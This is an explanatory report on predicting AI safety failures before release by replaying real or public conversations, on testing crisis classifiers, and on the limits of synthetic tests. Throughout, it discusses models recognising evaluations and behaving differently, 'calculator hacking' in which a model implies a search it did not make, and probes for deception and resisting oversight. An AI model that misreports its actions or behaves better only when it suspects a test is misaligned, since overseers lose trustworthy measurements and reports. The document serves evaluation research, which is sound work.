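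The researchers also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts were ties, because neither the old nor the new model failed on any extremism prompt. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. None of the 13 large changes involved self-harm.

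This comparison is only indirect evidence about synthetic tests, because the Challenging Prompts came from real users. Invented prompts might well predict real rates even less accurately, but the researchers did not use any to make forecasts.

### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. Assuming the rate was unchanged from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

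To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates, apart from chance, had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

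The researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the results. The rates differed by at most about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users wrote from one model to the next had a modest effect, at least over a few months without a major new feature.

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its safety reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2-fold when OpenAI tested the simulation on GPT-5.5's own conversations, and forecasts about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health replies from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. But OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Forecasts are much less useful if nobody can check them, so a developer who improves the method should also keep running the old version until its forecasts can be checked.

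### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and they may behave differently if they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of other GPT-5.2 runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

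Most of the clues cited in the model's reasoning were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". These evaluations were coding tasks, exam questions and scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They did not include invented messages from people in crisis, which might be harder to recognise as tests.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In the scenarios designed to tempt GPT-5.2, its reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. Most runs therefore contained no such remark, but the rate was still much higher than the 0.018% found in real conversations.

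A safety classifier built on a language model could label a synthetic message differently because it recognizes a test, especially if it reasons before choosing a label. Given a tidy description of a suicidal patient, the model might infer that someone is testing whether it detects suicide risk and therefore flag the message. A real message with the same facts would lack this clue. The model might instead decide that the person is invented, so nobody is in danger, and leave the message unflagged. Synthetic tests could therefore understate or overstate how often the classifier misses real cases.

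A developer can check whether a classifier treats test-like conversations differently by writing the same facts in the style of a test case and in the style of a real chat, then comparing the labels. If the classifier writes out its reasoning, the developer can also search that reasoning for remarks about tests, though finding none doesn't rule out that the classifier recognized the test.

Models can still suspect a test when it replays real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of runs. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation and 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from several models.

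Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion does not explain Astra's better result.

Coding tasks are harder to replay than chats because the model runs commands and reads the results. OpenAI uses a second language model to imitate those results. To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original files, past results and other records.

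Testers could apply the same method to synthetic crisis messages by pairing them with real ones. A result near 50% would show only that this judge can't tell them apart, and the synthetic set might still leave out rare expressions.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five newer models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in private data.

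Forecasts from WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

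These results are useful even though the conversations were two or three years old. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although no earlier model had shown this behaviour and the WildChat conversations took place long before it appeared. Recorded messages can therefore reveal faults that first appear in later models.

WildChat was much less useful for forecasting six kinds of behaviour connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight behaviours that include all six, and the two figures can't both be simple averages of the same errors. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical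 measure, which makes sense because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

The same study has some of the best evidence that a synthetic test can rank systems much as real prompts do. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting human oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

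Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, so both methods may measure general quality rather than the serious dangers Petri is meant to find. They don't know which is right, but comparing the rankings separately for each kind of misbehaviour would help to decide.

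If newer models tend to do better on both tests, the rankings will agree closely even if the tests measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a stricter check.

The judge may also have been biased toward OpenAI's models, since OpenAI made it too. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk, and when they repeated the ranking with another judge, it barely changed. But the second judge was OpenAI's o3, so this does little to rule out a bias shared by the company's models.

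Even perfect agreement on the order would not make Petri's failure rates realistic, and synthetic and real results don't always agree on the order. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), simulated users drew out significantly more unsafe replies about self-harm from GPT-5.6 Sol than from the model it replaced, but an experiment with real users found no such increase. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the problem may rarely matter in practice. There may also have been an increase among real users that was too small for the experiment to detect. Researchers would need about 470,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 unsafe replies per 100,000. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement.

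### Replaying conversations through a new classifier

A classifier is easier to test on recorded conversations than a chatbot is, because it only reads a message and returns a label, so nobody has to simulate tools or generate a reply. If the developer runs the new classifier exactly as the product will, they can use the share of recorded messages it flags to forecast how many flags reviewers will receive, without needing a grader.

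Checking whether the flags are right still requires human labels, but the developer can save work by focusing on messages where the old and new classifiers differ. Suppose they differ on 2,000 messages in a sample of a million. Clinicians read those 2,000 and find 60 dangerous messages that only the new classifier flagged and 25 that only the old one flagged. The new classifier catches 35 more dangerous messages in the sample. Messages that both flag or both miss don't affect this difference.

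The developer would still not know the new classifier's miss rate. Estimating it would require clinicians to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as in the Ash audit.

Recordings also reflect the effects of the old classifier. If a banner led a user to stop writing about suicide, the later messages can't show what the user would have written without it. A replay is most reliable up to the first message on which the two classifiers disagree, because until then the product would have responded the same way with either one. The recordings should also be recent. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although product changes may have contributed.

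### Where recordings run out

A new product has no recordings, and those from another product may come from users with different needs, so the new product's developer has to start with invented cases. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper from the bank Nubank, describes a reasonable use for them. Before launch, the bank's developers tested customer-service agents on simulated customers, running 100 conversations in under ten minutes. They found failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank still relied on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

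Recorded conversations also can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no failures rules out only rates above about 3 in a million.

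Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. That would help with rare failures whose triggers already occur in the recordings. It can't show how a system responds to a danger that no recorded user has mentioned, so testers still have to write those cases.

Outsiders have the least data to test with. WildChat is public, but people who agreed to publish their chats probably left out many of their most private ones, so it is a doubtful source for testing a crisis classifier. A company could run an outside auditor's test on its private recordings and publish only the totals, but the auditor would have to trust the company's account of how it chose the conversations unless someone independent could inspect the sampling.
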